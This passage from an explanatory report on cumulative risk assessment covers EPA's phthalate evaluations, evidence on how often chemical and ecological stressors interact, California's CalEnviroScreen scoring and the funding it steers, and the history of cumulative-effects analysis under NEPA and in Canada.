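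EPA (2025) announced those decisions on 31 December. It found that five phthalates, all those in the table except DINP, pose unreasonable risks to workers across a total of 23 uses, and that four of the five also pose unreasonable risks to the environment. It found no such risk to consumers or the general population from the products it covered. According to *EPA to Regulate Uses of Five Phthalates* (2026), from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, all but one of the final evaluations listed fewer risky uses for workers than the drafts had. EPA's next step is to write rules.

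The evaluations do not examine food, food packaging, cosmetics or medical devices as sources, because other agencies regulate them. The urine samples used in the calculation do pick up phthalates from food, but EPA cannot act on that part of the total under this law. According to the consultancy TRC, the Food and Drug Administration announced its own evaluation on 27 May 2026 of eight phthalates that manufacturers may use in materials that touch food, so two agencies are now examining different parts of a person's exposure.

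### How often substances interact

All of this arithmetic assumes that chemicals do not strengthen or weaken each other's effects, but some do. Organophosphate insecticides, for instance, block the enzymes that insects and other animals use to break down pyrethroids, another family of insecticides, so the pyrethroids do more damage.

Martin and colleagues collected 1,220 experiments on mixtures published between 2007 and 2018. In 557, the experimenters had reported that the mixture did not behave additively, and the reviewers had enough data to recalculate 388 of these. They called a mixture additive if the concentration that produced the effect was within a factor of two of the concentration that dose addition predicted. On this test, 65 percent of the mixtures were additive, 20 percent synergistic and 15 percent antagonistic. Since the reviewers started from experiments that claimed a departure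 from additivity, synergy is probably rarer among mixtures in general. Cedergreen had earlier found synergy in about 7 percent of 194 two-chemical mixtures, according to *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health* (2026), although her figure for antifouling agents, which keep organisms from growing on ships, was 26 percent.

If Martin and colleagues had allowed a difference of only about 20 to 25 percent, instead of a factor of two, they would have classed just 19 percent of the 388 mixtures as additive. A factor of two may be reasonable, because laboratories often get results that far apart when they test the same chemical, but it means that mixtures classed as additive may be only roughly additive.

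Some exceptions are extreme. A mixture of five parabens, which are preservatives, blocked a male hormone receptor in cultured cells at a hundredth of the predicted concentration. A fungicide and a pyrethroid together immobilized water fleas at about a thirtieth of the predicted concentration, and at levels that occur in the environment. In one study, pregnant rats received a mixture of the phthalate DEHP, two fungicides and a drug. Their male offspring had malformations of the penis at a quarter of the predicted dose, but two other signs of disrupted male development in the same animals followed dose addition. The same mixture can therefore be synergistic for one outcome and additive for another.

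Ecologists, who study a wider range of stressors, have found interactions more often. Crain, Kroeker and Halpern (2008), in *Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems*, reviewed 171 studies in which researchers manipulated two or more stressors in marine and coastal systems. The combined effect was additive in 26 percent, synergistic in 36 percent and antagonistic in 38 percent. Adding a third stressor significantly changed the interaction in two-thirds of cases and doubled the number of synergistic interactions. Most of the experiments tested only two stressors in a laboratory, so the team suspected that synergy is quite common in nature, where there are nearly always more.

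A newer meta-analysis, *Quantifying synergistic interactions* (Cedergreen, Pedersen and Fredensborg, 2023), reached a similar result. It examined how many insects and other arthropods died in 1,064 combinations of a chemical and a parasite. Synergy was significantly more frequent than either antagonism or no interaction. However, synergy was more common where over 10 percent of the animals died without any stressor, and where the stressors had weak effects by themselves, so some of it may come from the design of the experiments rather than from biology.

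These reviews are hard to compare because they define "no interaction" differently. Suppose warm water alone kills 40 percent of shellfish, a pollutant alone kills 50 percent, and the two together kill 80 percent. Simple addition predicts 90 percent, so the result is antagonistic. The multiplicative model, which works like response addition, predicts 70 percent, so the result is synergistic. Crain and colleagues used simple addition, as *Are experiment sample sizes adequate to detect biologically important interactions between multiple stressors?* (2022) notes, while Cedergreen and colleagues used the multiplicative model. Small experiments add to the difficulty, because random variation can hide a real interaction, and researchers may then record the result as additive.

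### Air pollution, violence and asthma

The stressors in these experiments were chemical, physical or biological. The best-known attempt to test a social stressor together with pollution is a study of children in East Boston, a working-class district crossed by highways and airport roads. In *Synergistic Effects of Traffic-Related Air Pollution and Exposure to Violence*, Clougherty, Levy and colleagues (2007) followed up 413 children whose mothers had joined a study during pregnancy. They estimated the nitrogen dioxide at each child's home from traffic and population data and monthly measurements at 13 sites over 18 years. To measure exposure to violence, they used a 1997 questionnaire in which caregivers reported whether the child had seen someone hit, stabbed or shot, or had heard gunshots, and combined the answers into a single score with a statistical model. About a quarter of the children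 had asthma, according to their parents.

Violence by itself was not associated with asthma, and neither was pollution among children with below-median violence scores. Among children with above-median scores, the odds of asthma were 63 percent higher for every 4.3 parts per billion of extra nitrogen dioxide (95 percent confidence interval, 14 to 133 percent). For children who had always lived in the area, whose exposure the team could estimate better, the odds were 2.4 times as high. The researchers attribute this to chronic stress, which they say disturbs the immune system and primes children to react to pollution. Adding the separate effects of violence and of pollution among children with lower violence scores would have predicted almost no extra asthma.

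The Boston study was small, and caregivers of only 417 of the 888 babies originally enrolled completed the violence questionnaire. The team tried seven periods of exposure to pollution and used the one that best predicted asthma, the year of diagnosis, which makes a chance finding more likely. Three other measures of violence and distress did not give significant results. The researchers adjusted for the mother's education, smoking and asthma, but families who see more violence may also differ in other ways, such as living in damper housing. An experiment on rats that Clougherty and colleagues published in 2010, in which such differences could not arise, gives some support. The rats breathed fast and shallowly only when they had both chronic stress and high levels of particle pollution, according to *Stress–Pollution Interactions*. The evidence suggests that stress can make pollution more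 harmful, but the size of the effect in the Boston study could easily be wrong.

### Is addition a good default?

Regulators can't test every mixture, so they need a default assumption. Toxicologists commonly recommend dose addition even when they do not know how the chemicals in a mixture act, as *A Comparative Multi-System Approach to Characterizing Bioactivity of Commonly Occurring Chemicals* explains. Martin and colleagues defend this practice because dose addition is usually accurate to within a factor of two and needs data only on single chemicals, which regulators often have. They would supplement it with a list of chemical families known to interact, such as the insecticides described above. The practical alternative is to keep assessing chemicals one by one, which assumes that the others contribute nothing.

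In 2020 the Netherlands and Sweden proposed an even simpler method for EU chemicals law, called a mixture assessment factor, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *Review confirms additive approach for chemical mixtures*. Regulators would lower the acceptable exposure to each chemical by a fixed factor to leave room for the others, without having to find out which chemicals a person is actually exposed to.

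Critics reply that a good average can hide large errors in both directions. Overestimates and underestimates of toxicity nearly balance across the 388 mixtures in the data of Martin and colleagues, but each community is exposed to a particular mixture. If its chemicals weaken one another, as experimenters seem to find more often with metals, regulators may impose costs for little benefit. If they strengthen one another, people may be harmed even when the index is below 1. The largest errors were underestimates, with the most synergistic mixture 100 times as potent as predicted and the most antagonistic about 9 times less potent than predicted. Regulators also can't easily tell in advance which case they face. Griffen and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking our approach to multiple stressor studies in marine environments*, found few patterns that would help predict when stressors add up and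 when they interact.

The defenders of addition seem to have the stronger argument for chemicals that cause the same harm. A sum that is wrong by a factor of two is still more accurate than a method that leaves out five of six phthalates, and safety factors can absorb much of the error. But their evidence comes almost entirely from simple laboratory tests. About 80 percent of the 1,220 experiments used only two or three chemicals, and 6.3 percent examined the levels found in the environment. The case for addition is much weaker for stressors of different kinds. The marine studies found additive effects in only about a quarter of cases, and in East Boston addition would have missed the effect altogether.

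### What the method needs

To add up the effects of several stressors, an assessor needs a common outcome, a measured dose of each stressor, and a known relation between dose and response. Applying this method to AI would require the same things.

The phthalate assessment shows how much regulators can leave out when they require a common outcome. A seventh phthalate, DIDP, damages the liver, but EPA left it out because it does not disrupt male development as the others do. The advisers suggested a second outcome, such as liver damage, harm to the developing brain or effects on female reproduction. EPA declined, partly because the liver effects in rodents may not carry over to people and partly because it had too little data on the brain and reproductive effects of some of the phthalates. The total therefore leaves out any damage to female reproduction.

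Phthalate doses are easier to measure than those of most pollutants, because the body excretes phthalates within hours and they can be traced in urine. But there are no national urine data for children under four, and the advisers noted that a national survey was unlikely to include heavily exposed workers.

The relation between dose and response must also hold at the doses people receive. Most of the rat data on DEHP come from doses of 100 milligrams per kilogram or more, far above what people normally take in. EPA rejected one of the most serious outcomes, a malformation of the penis, as a basis for the potency factors, partly because its advisers warned that the defect appears only above a threshold, which would make it very hard to model at low doses.

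Social stressors usually fail these tests. Clougherty and colleagues could rank children by the violence they had seen, but violence has no reference dose, so it has no hazard quotient to add to that of nitrogen dioxide. Regulators who want to count such burdens have mostly given up calculating a combined risk and score whole communities instead.

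## How do regulators score communities that face many burdens at once?

Regulators usually score a community that faces poverty, diesel exhaust and contaminated drinking water by building a composite index. They put many indicators on one scale, weight them and combine them into a single score. An indicator is a measurable stand-in for a burden, such as the weight of pesticide farmers apply per square mile.

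The best-known index is CalEnviroScreen, which California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) first released in 2013. *Encoding Justice with Data*, a study of such tools, covers documented versions in six other states, including New York and Michigan.

### From 23 indicators to one score

CalEnviroScreen ranks census tracts, areas that typically have 2,500 to 8,000 residents. The current version, 5.0, came out in July 2026 and covers all 9,106 tracts in California. OEHHA's *CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Technical Report* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) works through the calculation for a tract in Parlier, southeast of Fresno.

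| Group | Indicators | Parlier's average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Ozone, fine particles, children's lead risk from housing, diesel particles, drinking water contaminants, pesticides, toxic releases, traffic | 64.57 |
| Environmental effects | Cleanup sites, groundwater threats, hazardous waste, impaired waters, small sources of toxic air pollution, solid waste | 40.96 |
| Sensitive populations | Asthma, heart attacks, diabetes, low birth weight | 88.54 |
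| Socioeconomic factors | Education, housing costs, linguistic isolation, poverty, unemployment | 81.27 |

OEHHA converts each indicator to a percentile, the percentage of tracts with a lower value. Parlier's tract is at the 99.85th percentile for drinking water contaminants but only the 14.65th for traffic. The agency averages the percentiles within each group and then combines the groups in pairs. In the pollution pair, environmental effects count half as much as exposures:

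(64.57 + 0.5 × 40.96) ÷ 1.5 = 56.70

The population result is the unweighted average of 88.54 and 81.27, or 84.91. OEHHA then divides each result by the highest in the state (82.39 for pollution and 96.71 for population) and multiplies by 10. That gives Parlier 6.88 for pollution and 8.78 for population. The final score is the product of these two numbers, 60.41 out of 100, which puts the tract in the top 5 percent.

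Percentiles are easy to explain and work for any kind of data, but they discard magnitude. If one tract's water is ten times as contaminated as the next worst, the two still get almost the same percentile. August and colleagues accept this partly because they doubt that the raw data are accurate enough for finer comparisons. They also want the score to identify places with many high burdens, and a scale that kept magnitudes could raise the scores of places with a few extreme ones.

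Multiplying the pollution and population scores instead of adding them has a large effect on the ranking. If one neighborhood scores 9 for pollution and 1 for population, and another scores 5 for both, adding gives each a total of 10, but multiplying gives them 9 and 25. August and colleagues defend multiplying with evidence that disadvantage makes pollution more harmful, as in the East Boston asthma study. In one study of older women, the link between fine particles and cardiovascular disease was 50 percent stronger in poorer neighborhoods. They add that some people may be ten times as sensitive to a chemical as others, and that emergency planners already multiply threat by vulnerability.

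The evidence supports some kind of interaction, but it doesn't establish this formula. A tract with a population score of 9 gets three times as many points for the same pollution as a tract with a score of 3. No experiment produced that ratio, and it is twice the ratio of 1.5 in the study of older women.

### How one weight can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, Eastgate is a neighborhood beside a freeway, and Millbrook is a neighborhood among closed factories and old dumps. For simplicity, the highest average in the state is 100, so scaling only means dividing by 10.

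| | Eastgate | Millbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 80 | 48 |
| Environmental effects | 20 | 72 |
| Population average | 70 | 70 |
| Pollution average, effects at half weight | 60 | 56 |
| **Score at half weight** | **42.0** | **39.2** |
| Pollution average, effects at full weight | 50 | 60 |
| **Score at full weight** | **35.0** | **42.0** |

Eastgate ranks higher when environmental effects get half weight, as they do in California, but Millbrook ranks higher when they count as much as exposures. If the state had money for only one of them, the choice of weight would determine which one got it.

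OEHHA uses the half weight because a dump or cleanup site shows that pollutants are present in a community, while the exposure indicators come closer to measuring people's contact with them. That is a good reason for a weight below 1, but it supports 0.4 or 0.7 as well as it supports 0.5, and in this example the order reverses at a weight of about 0.62.

### The money that follows the score

California law reserves a share of the revenue from the state's carbon market for "disadvantaged communities". OEHHA's parent agency, CalEPA, decides which tracts qualify, mainly using CalEnviroScreen. Tracts with scores in the top quarter qualify, and about 10 million people live in them.

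Huynh, Chin, Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*, estimated that designation raised a tract's funding by 104 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 62 to 145 percent). The increase totaled $2.08 billion over four years across 2,007 tracts, or about $1 million per tract.

The researchers also rebuilt the 2021 version of the tool using other reasonable health measures, ways of putting the indicators on one scale, and ways of combining them. An earlier version of the paper, *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (2023), reports that 16.1 percent of all tracts, or about 1,290 of 8,035, could gain or lose the designation depending on these choices. That is a large share, since only a quarter of tracts qualify.

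The 16.1 percent figure is for all the alternatives combined, and single changes had smaller effects. For example, replacing percentiles with z-scores, which measure how far a value lies from the average and so preserve magnitude, changed the set of designated tracts by 5.3 percent. But Huynh and colleagues did not try every plausible alternative, so they think they probably underestimated the instability.

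The instability is worst near the cutoff, where it matters most. A tract at the 75th percentile could move within a range of 44 percentile ranks depending on the model, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th. The index is therefore fairly reliable at identifying the most burdened places but poor at separating a tract that just qualifies from one that just misses. August and colleagues similarly describe the results as most useful for finding communities that score highly. Applying a cutoff at the top quarter requires finer distinctions.

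Some choices also shift money from one disadvantaged group to another. Low birth weight is especially common among Black infants, and it was one of three health indicators in the version that Huynh and colleagues audited. Adding others, such as cancer or kidney disease, would be medically sensible, but low birth weight would then count for less and some tracts with large Black populations would lose their designation. Measuring lung disease through surveys instead of emergency room visits for asthma would help tracts with many immigrants, who tend to use emergency rooms less. An official who wanted to favor one political party could adjust the model to shift designations toward that party by up to 39 percent.

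OEHHA's developers concede that the method is sensitive to such choices. August and colleagues respond that public input shapes the tool, that anyone can reproduce it, and that continuing scrutiny guards against misuse. This is a strong answer to concerns about manipulation, since Huynh and colleagues could audit the tool so thoroughly only because OEHHA publishes its data and methods. It is a weaker answer to concerns about instability, because publishing the formula doesn't make the scores less sensitive to its weights.

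Huynh and colleagues suggested that the state combine several models and designate any tract that qualifies under one of them. CalEPA had already done something similar in 2022, when it let tracts from the 2017 list keep their status. The researchers calculated that accepting tracts from either version cut the model's sensitivity by about 41 percent, and that adding their own alternative as a third model cut it by 71 percent. This approach designates more tracts, so the same money has to cover more places.

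By 2026 Huynh wanted a more basic change. In a comment to CalEPA, The Upstream Evidence Project's *2026 DAC Designation* (2026), he and two colleagues urged the agency not to rely on a composite score alone for such decisions. They argued that a tract with the state's worst water should not miss out because its air is clean. They would rather designate communities by individual indicators, so that money for clean water goes where the water is bad. A federal screening tool under the Biden administration worked this way. For example, a tract could qualify if it was at or above the 90th percentile for wastewater discharge and the 65th for low income. CalEPA has moved slightly in this direction by including tracts with the top 5 percent of pollution scores on its preliminary 2026 list, whatever their population scores.

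Single-indicator rules have the opposite weakness. A neighborhood at the 85th percentile for all 23 indicators would fall below every 90th-percentile cutoff, although it is probably among the most burdened places in the state. Cumulative assessment is meant to find such places. An agency could reasonably use a composite score to find them and single indicators to decide what kind of help to send.

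### Double counting, hidden weights and missing data

Diesel exhaust can aggravate a child's asthma. CalEnviroScreen counts the exhaust on the pollution side and asthma emergency visits on the population side, then multiplies the two, so it can count the same damage twice. August and colleagues acknowledge that pollution probably contributes to asthma, heart disease and low birth weight. They include these conditions because people who have them are more susceptible to further pollution, and because it is hard to attribute most illness to pollution alone. This reasoning holds if the score is meant to show where more pollution would do the most damage, but it also means the score should not be read as a total of harm already done.

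Indicators on the same side overlap too. Fine particles, diesel particles and traffic are three of the eight exposure indicators, and a neighborhood beside a freeway will probably score high on all three. Heavy pesticide use gives a farming community only one high percentile.

Averaging within groups also creates weights that nobody chose directly. Each exposure indicator makes up about 8 percent of the pollution average, while each health indicator makes up 12.5 percent of the population average because there are fewer health indicators. When OEHHA added diabetes in version 5.0, low birth weight's share of the population average fell from about 17 percent to 12.5 percent. Huynh and colleagues had warned about this kind of dilution, although the net effect depends on where diabetes is common.

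Several people who commented on the draft of CalEnviroScreen 5.0 asked for different weights. OEHHA replied in *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) that changes to the model's structure were not feasible for this version and needed longer research and consultation. It plans to consider weighting alongside climate data for version 6.0, and will start evaluating that data in 2027.

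OEHHA also has to choose how to treat missing data. A tract with no hazardous waste facilities gets a zero for that indicator, but a tract with missing data gets no score for it. OEHHA then averages the tract's other indicators, which treats the missing one as if it were typical of them. According to Source Cooperative (2026), which hosts a copy of the data, 73 tracts have no overall score because too few people live there or too many population indicators are missing.

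Unreliable data are a bigger problem than missing data. The census survey behind the poverty and unemployment figures may undercount undocumented and homeless people, and its estimates for small areas are unstable. Earlier versions of the tool left out estimates with large margins of error. Version 5.0 keeps them because August and colleagues found that excluding them had little effect on overall scores and made the method harder to follow. OEHHA generally responds that these are the best statewide data available and that local decisions also need local data.

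Finally, every score is relative. If pollution fell by half in every tract, all the percentiles and scores would stay the same. August and colleagues therefore warn against using CalEnviroScreen to follow trends or to predict the effects of a proposed project. A permitting board can use an index to see that a neighborhood is already heavily burdened, but it needs another method to estimate what a new factory would do there.

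### The process around the score

EPA's 2024 interim framework treats a composite score as one of several tools. Another is a matrix, in which an agency sets separate thresholds for pollution and social vulnerability, as New Jersey does when it decides on permits. The framework places all of these methods within a four-phase process.

During initiation, staff find out what the law allows, how much time they have and what worries the community. During scoping and problem formulation, they choose the stressors, the area, the period and the decisions to compare. During assessment, they describe the baseline and estimate how each option would change it. The last phase, informing decisions, concerns how each option would affect people, especially those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

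EPA illustrates a similar process with Cuyahoga County, Ohio, where residents raised concerns about lead after a smelter explosion. The agency checked a national screening map and began sending information about lead to schools and childcare centers within five miles. Discussions with local partners then expanded to the health of Black mothers, air quality and asthma. EPA and its partners agreed on actions and drafted a community plan without needing a single number for the county's total burden.

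The people affected take part throughout the five-step version from the National Academies' committee. Its monitoring step fills a gap by letting assessors learn whether their predictions were right. The economist Janet Currie gave an example at the committee's first workshop. After Pennsylvania and New Jersey introduced electronic tolls, cars idled less at toll plazas, and premature births and low birth weights among nearby families fell by about 10 percent.

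The committee's case study of East Palestine shows what the wider process adds. A freight train derailed there in February 2023, and the controlled detonation of some cars sent a black plume over the town. EPA took its traditional approach of sampling for individual pollutants. Reilly (2025) reports in *National Academies panel urges more cumulative pollution assessments* that the committee found such assessments "have failed to capture the full scope of harm".

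A cumulative assessment of East Palestine would begin with residents' accounts of what they had experienced and what they feared. Assessors would then consider the plume together with conditions that could make the same exposure worse, including poverty, existing illness and poor access to doctors. *The East Palestine Chemical Disaster*, an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, places the surrounding communities between the 73rd and 83rd percentiles nationally for low income. Officials who only compare air samples with legal limits have to choose between more cleanup and none, but a wider assessment could also lead them to fund a clinic or long-term health checks. Afterward they would follow residents' health to see whether the measures had worked.

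The committee concluded that its five steps can make such actions more effective. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited because the committee was testing its own procedure and, in East Palestine, was examining a past disaster.

At the workshop, William Boyd of the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that adding cumulative assessment to ordinary risk assessment could slow down regulators who already take decades over some chemicals. He would rather use simple signs of hazard to trigger early action. The committee's process requires more information than that, so agencies that adopt it would have to guard against the delay he warned of.

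### Why the committee separates stressors from resources

The committee prefers to list resources, such as a clinic or affordable housing, separately from stressors, rather than count the lack of a clinic as one. CalEnviroScreen illustrates why that is useful.

A commenter on version 5.0 asked OEHHA to include tree cover, which protects people from heat. The agency agreed that trees matter but left them out because tree cover is not an indicator of pollution or of vulnerability to it, and it was unclear how it would fit the model. Two neighborhoods can therefore have the same score but need different help, because one has shade, a clinic and strong local organizations and the other has none of these.

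Separate lists of stressors and resources also discourage assessors from subtracting one from the other. A park does not remove lead from a child's blood, so deducting the park would understate the harm. With two lists, officials can consider both reducing stressors and adding resources. HEI Energy's *Roadmap to Health* (2025), a guide to cumulative assessment, makes the related point that looking at the full range of influences lets decision-makers build on the good ones while avoiding the bad. But two lists cannot produce a ranking, so an agency dividing a fixed budget still has to decide how much a missing clinic counts.

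### Residents' testimony as evidence

Lived experience means what people know about their conditions from living in them. Under EPA's framework, assessors can use this qualitative evidence alongside measurements, and should describe how strong each piece of evidence is and where it conflicts with others. The committee gathered such evidence at an online town hall in December 2024, where members of the public described the stressors in their communities and what they hoped an assessment could do, according to the National Academies' *Liaison Virtual Town Hall*.

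The main argument for using testimony is that official data have gaps. Currie told the workshop that large parts of the United States have no EPA monitor for fine particles, including places where levels are probably high, and that gaps in water testing had left people in places such as Flint, Michigan, exposed for decades. Na'Taki Osborne Jelks, of Spelman College, argued that residents' knowledge can fill some of these gaps. Residents may know that a truck route has moved, or that families eat fish from a polluted creek, long before either fact appears in a database.

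When OEHHA published a draft of CalEnviroScreen in January 2026, the score for a tract in Bayview-Hunters Point, a San Francisco neighborhood beside a contaminated former naval shipyard, had fallen sharply. Residents objected that the pollution had not gone away. OEHHA rechecked its data and found that it had accidentally omitted part of the diesel emissions and had left a large producer of hazardous waste out of the tract because of a wrong address. It corrected both errors in the final version.

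The residents were only partly right about why the score had moved. The tract's population had doubled, and OEHHA thinks that wealthier newcomers in new housing lowered its population score. Their arrival did not improve the surroundings of long-time residents, so the agency added a warning to its map for tracts whose scores had changed sharply. Between versions 4.0 and 5.0, 183 tracts moved by more than 30 percentile points. Most of the drops among formerly high-scoring tracts came from new census boundaries.

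In this case testimony prompted a check of the records, which settled the matter. Testimony is strong evidence about where and when people are exposed and how a burden affects their lives. It is weaker evidence about causes, since a resident who develops asthma usually can't tell whether the refinery, the damp or her family history is responsible. It is also uneven, because people who have time and are organized are more likely to speak at a hearing. An assessor can reduce these problems by seeking out people who don't attend and checking what they report against other data, but that takes money and time.

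### What became of both documents

EPA never completed the interim framework. In February 2025, trade associations for industries including mining, farming and manufacturing asked the new administration to drop it in a letter, *Request for Withdrawal of EPA's Interim Framework* (2025). A group of states took the opposite position in Oregon Department of Justice's *Multistate Comment Letter on US EPA Interim Framework on Cumulative Impacts* (2025), promising to continue their own work on cumulative impacts whatever EPA did. EPA has since left the document online as a draft. EPA's *Tools and Resources* page, updated in October 2026, still lists it but refers to the "former" Office of Research and Development, which had led the research behind it. The framework was never binding even on EPA staff, so leaving it unfinished has much the same practical effect as withdrawing it.

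Some accounts describe the National Academies' report as cancelled and others as published, and both are correct. The report was public by 9 October 2025, when Reilly covered it. EPA ordered work to stop on 14 November, according to the National Academies. The order therefore ended the remaining work on the text but did not withdraw the committee's findings or recommendations.

California has continued to use both documents. August and colleagues cite them in support of version 5.0 and describe the tool as following the Academies' recommendations, but it still does not account for resources.

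## What has happened where the law required only that cumulative effects be studied?

For nearly fifty years, US federal agencies had to study how the effects of their projects would combine with the effects of other people's projects, but they could go ahead even if the combined effect was serious. The rule came from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the model for algorithmic impact assessment. Its history is a test of requiring agencies to disclose effects without requiring them to act on what they find.

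President Nixon signed NEPA on 1 January 1970. The impact statements it requires describe the likely effects of actions such as licensing a nuclear plant or selling timber from a national forest, and the alternatives to them. When an agency is unsure whether an action's effects will be significant enough to need a statement, it writes a shorter environmental assessment. In 2002 a federal appeals court put the yearly totals at about 45,000 assessments and 450 full statements. *Reconsidering NEPA* (Daniels, Follett and Salzman, 2021) reports that few people in Congress or the White House had expected much from the requirement. NEPA has since led to more lawsuits than all other US environmental laws combined, and more than 180 jurisdictions have similar laws.

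Behimer and Courchesne point out in *NEPA Without CEQ* that no court has ever overturned the substance of an agency's decision under NEPA. Plaintiffs can win by showing that the agency's study left out something important. The agency must then repair the study, but it may still approve the same project.

### Past, present and reasonably foreseeable

NEPA does not use the words "cumulative effects", but legislators had the problem in mind. A Senate committee complained in 1969 that agencies kept making important decisions in "small but steady increments" that repeated old mistakes. In 1975 a federal appeals court considered a plan by the Army Corps of Engineers to dump waste off the Connecticut coast. The Corps had studied its plan in isolation, although others wanted to dump at or near the same site, and the court required it to consider the proposals together.

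The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that NEPA created, made this practice a formal rule in 1978. It defined a cumulative impact as the combined effect of an action and other past, present or "reasonably foreseeable" actions, whoever undertakes them. Schultz (2012), in *History of the Cumulative Effects Analysis Requirement Under NEPA*, argues that the Council was mostly writing down what courts already required. Under the Council's definition, an agency deciding on the fourth factory in the soot example would have to count the three existing factories and any fifth one that a company had announced.

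Past actions matter when their effects persist, as when old logging has left a stream full of silt. Present actions include private ones that the agency does not control. Future actions caused more dispute, because nobody can study plans that do not exist yet. The Forest Service once called a future land exchange too speculative to analyze, but judges rejected this because the agency had already drafted the proposal and announced it in a press release. In another case, judges accepted that a planned timber sale was still too vague to analyze.

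Judges sometimes required agencies to study likely development even without a formal proposal. When the Corps considered a permit to fill part of a wetland on Galveston Island, Texas, an appeals court required it to consider the loss, though minor by itself, together with the wider development likely on the island.

### Who has to study a whole region?

The 1978 definition governs the study of one project. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court had already limited the duty to study a whole region. Environmental groups wanted the Interior Department and other agencies to prepare a single impact statement on coal development across the Northern Great Plains, in Wyoming, Montana and the Dakotas, before approving more of it. The Court refused to require one because the agencies had made local and national proposals but none for the region. Without a regional plan, the justices reasoned,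 nobody could predict how much coal development there would be or analyze its consequences.

The Court accepted that several pending proposals may need a joint study if they would affect a region together, but it left agencies wide discretion over which proposals to include and how to define the region. Justice Marshall, who partly dissented, objected that an impact statement should inform an agency while it is still developing a proposal. After *Kleppe*, an agency could approve one mine after another without having to add up their effects on the region, as long as it never proposed a regional plan. The Court noted that the groups could instead have challenged the statement for a particular project, and many later plaintiffs did so.

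### The steps of the 1997 guidance

The Council first explained in detail how to apply its definition in 1997, almost two decades after writing it. Its nonbinding handbook, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, sets out eleven steps in three stages. A proposed timber sale above a trout stream can illustrate them.

The first four steps set the scope. The agency identifies the important issues (here, the trout), chooses the area and period to study, and lists the other actions that affect the same fish, such as earlier timber sales, roads and farms. In the next three, it describes the trout population's capacity to withstand stress, the stresses already acting on it and how close they are to any legal limits, and the baseline. In the last four, it works out how logging harms trout, for example by washing silt into the stream, and estimates the size and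 significance of the total effect. It then changes its plans to reduce the harm, and monitors what happens.

The Council considered scope the hardest part, because an analysis that is too broad becomes unmanageable and one that is too narrow misses important effects. In its example, a single mining project involved 26 public projects by four agencies and 12 environmental issues. But the Council advised analysts to aim for a better decision rather than a perfect analysis. If information did not exist, agencies had to explain the gap but not do new research.

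### How agencies fared in court

Studies in the mid and late 1990s found that fewer than half of the environmental assessments they reviewed contained any cumulative analysis. Some of the others just stated that there were no cumulative effects.

Michael Smith's *Cumulative Impact Assessment under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2006) examined 25 rulings on cumulative impact analyses over ten years by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Challengers won 60 percent of the cases, and 8 of the 11 most recent. Agencies usually do much better in NEPA cases. They won 13 of the 20 that federal courts decided in 2005 (Swartz, *Recent NEPA Cases (2005)*) and 16 of 21 appeals in 2019 (Hudson, *Recent NEPA Case Law*). These figures cover different courts and years, but they suggest that cumulative analysis was a particular weakness for agencies.

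Smith found that agencies lost mainly for basic failures. They had left out the cumulative analysis altogether, omitted obvious projects, or asserted without evidence that there would be no cumulative effect. For example, the Forest Service planned a timber sale on Cuddy Mountain in Idaho and had proposed three more in the same roadless area. Its impact statement said only that future sales would affect more old-growth habitat, not how much old forest each would remove or whether they would affect the same woodpeckers. The statement for the land exchange had twelve sections on cumulative effects, but the judges found them too general, and one-sided because they considered only possible benefits.

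Some agencies also passed the duty from one document to another. A forest plan would leave cumulative effects to the studies of individual timber sales, and the study of a sale would refer back to the plan. In a case from Alaska's Tongass National Forest, the Forest Service argued first that its 1979 plan had covered cumulative effects, and then that its next plan would. The court rejected both arguments.

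Court records are a poor guide to the quality of the average study, because environmental groups tend to sue over the worst ones. Judges also differ. Schultz found that the Forest Service lost 13 of 19 cases about cumulative effects in the Ninth Circuit between 1998 and 2009 but won all three in the Tenth Circuit, which covers several Rocky Mountain states. She thinks the Ninth Circuit may have become more favorable to challengers in 1998. But many of the losses involved studies that left out the cumulative analysis entirely, which even a lenient judge would find hard to excuse.

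### The Canadian critique

Canada made cumulative assessment compulsory in federal reviews in 1995, and specialists there were also dissatisfied. Greig (2008), in *Refocusing Cumulative Effects Assessment*, called its performance "hugely disappointing". Two years earlier, he and Peter Duinker had argued that assessments like Canada's did more harm than good, because people might believe that a river or a caribou herd was being looked after when it was not.

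Duinker and Greig's main objection was that cumulative assessment is poorly suited to reviewing a single project. A company wants approval at the lowest cost and has little reason to investigate the effects of neighboring projects. Some assessors Duinker and Greig knew of had also been unable to obtain other companies' development plans. Assessors usually began by studying the project alone and added a short chapter on cumulative effects at the end. Some defended this order by arguing that a project with no significant effect of its own cannot have a significant cumulative effect.

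Duinker and Greig showed why this is wrong with the example of a stream whose fish are unharmed until people take more than 70 percent of the water. One project takes 40 percent and another takes 35. Neither would harm the fish by itself, but together they take 75 percent, with devastating results.

They wanted governments to assess whole regions, such as watersheds, and to recover some of the cost from companies that used the results. They acknowledged that their critique rested on career experience rather than a formal review of documents. But in 2001 Baxter, Ross and Spaling had found weak analysis and follow-up in twelve Canadian assessments. In *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways*, Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker (2016) still judged practice "wanting" and progress slow.

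### How a large total disappears

Three faults recur in both countries, and each can make a serious combined harm look small.

Assessors can miss harm by drawing the boundary of the study area too narrowly. In a wildlife assessment for a Montana timber sale, the Forest Service chose an area that excluded a sheep-grazing site less than two miles away, although another federal study had found that the site significantly affected grizzly bears. A boundary that is too wide can also hide harm. If a mine dries up 40 of a valley's 100 springs, the loss is only 0.4 percent when measured across a state that has 10,000.

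Assessors can also treat a damaged environment as normal, because each new study starts from the conditions that earlier projects left behind. This problem is called the shifting baseline. Suppose a region has 10,000 acres of old forest and each timber sale removes 2 percent of what remains. Every study reports a loss of 2 percent, but after 35 sales fewer than 5,000 acres are left.

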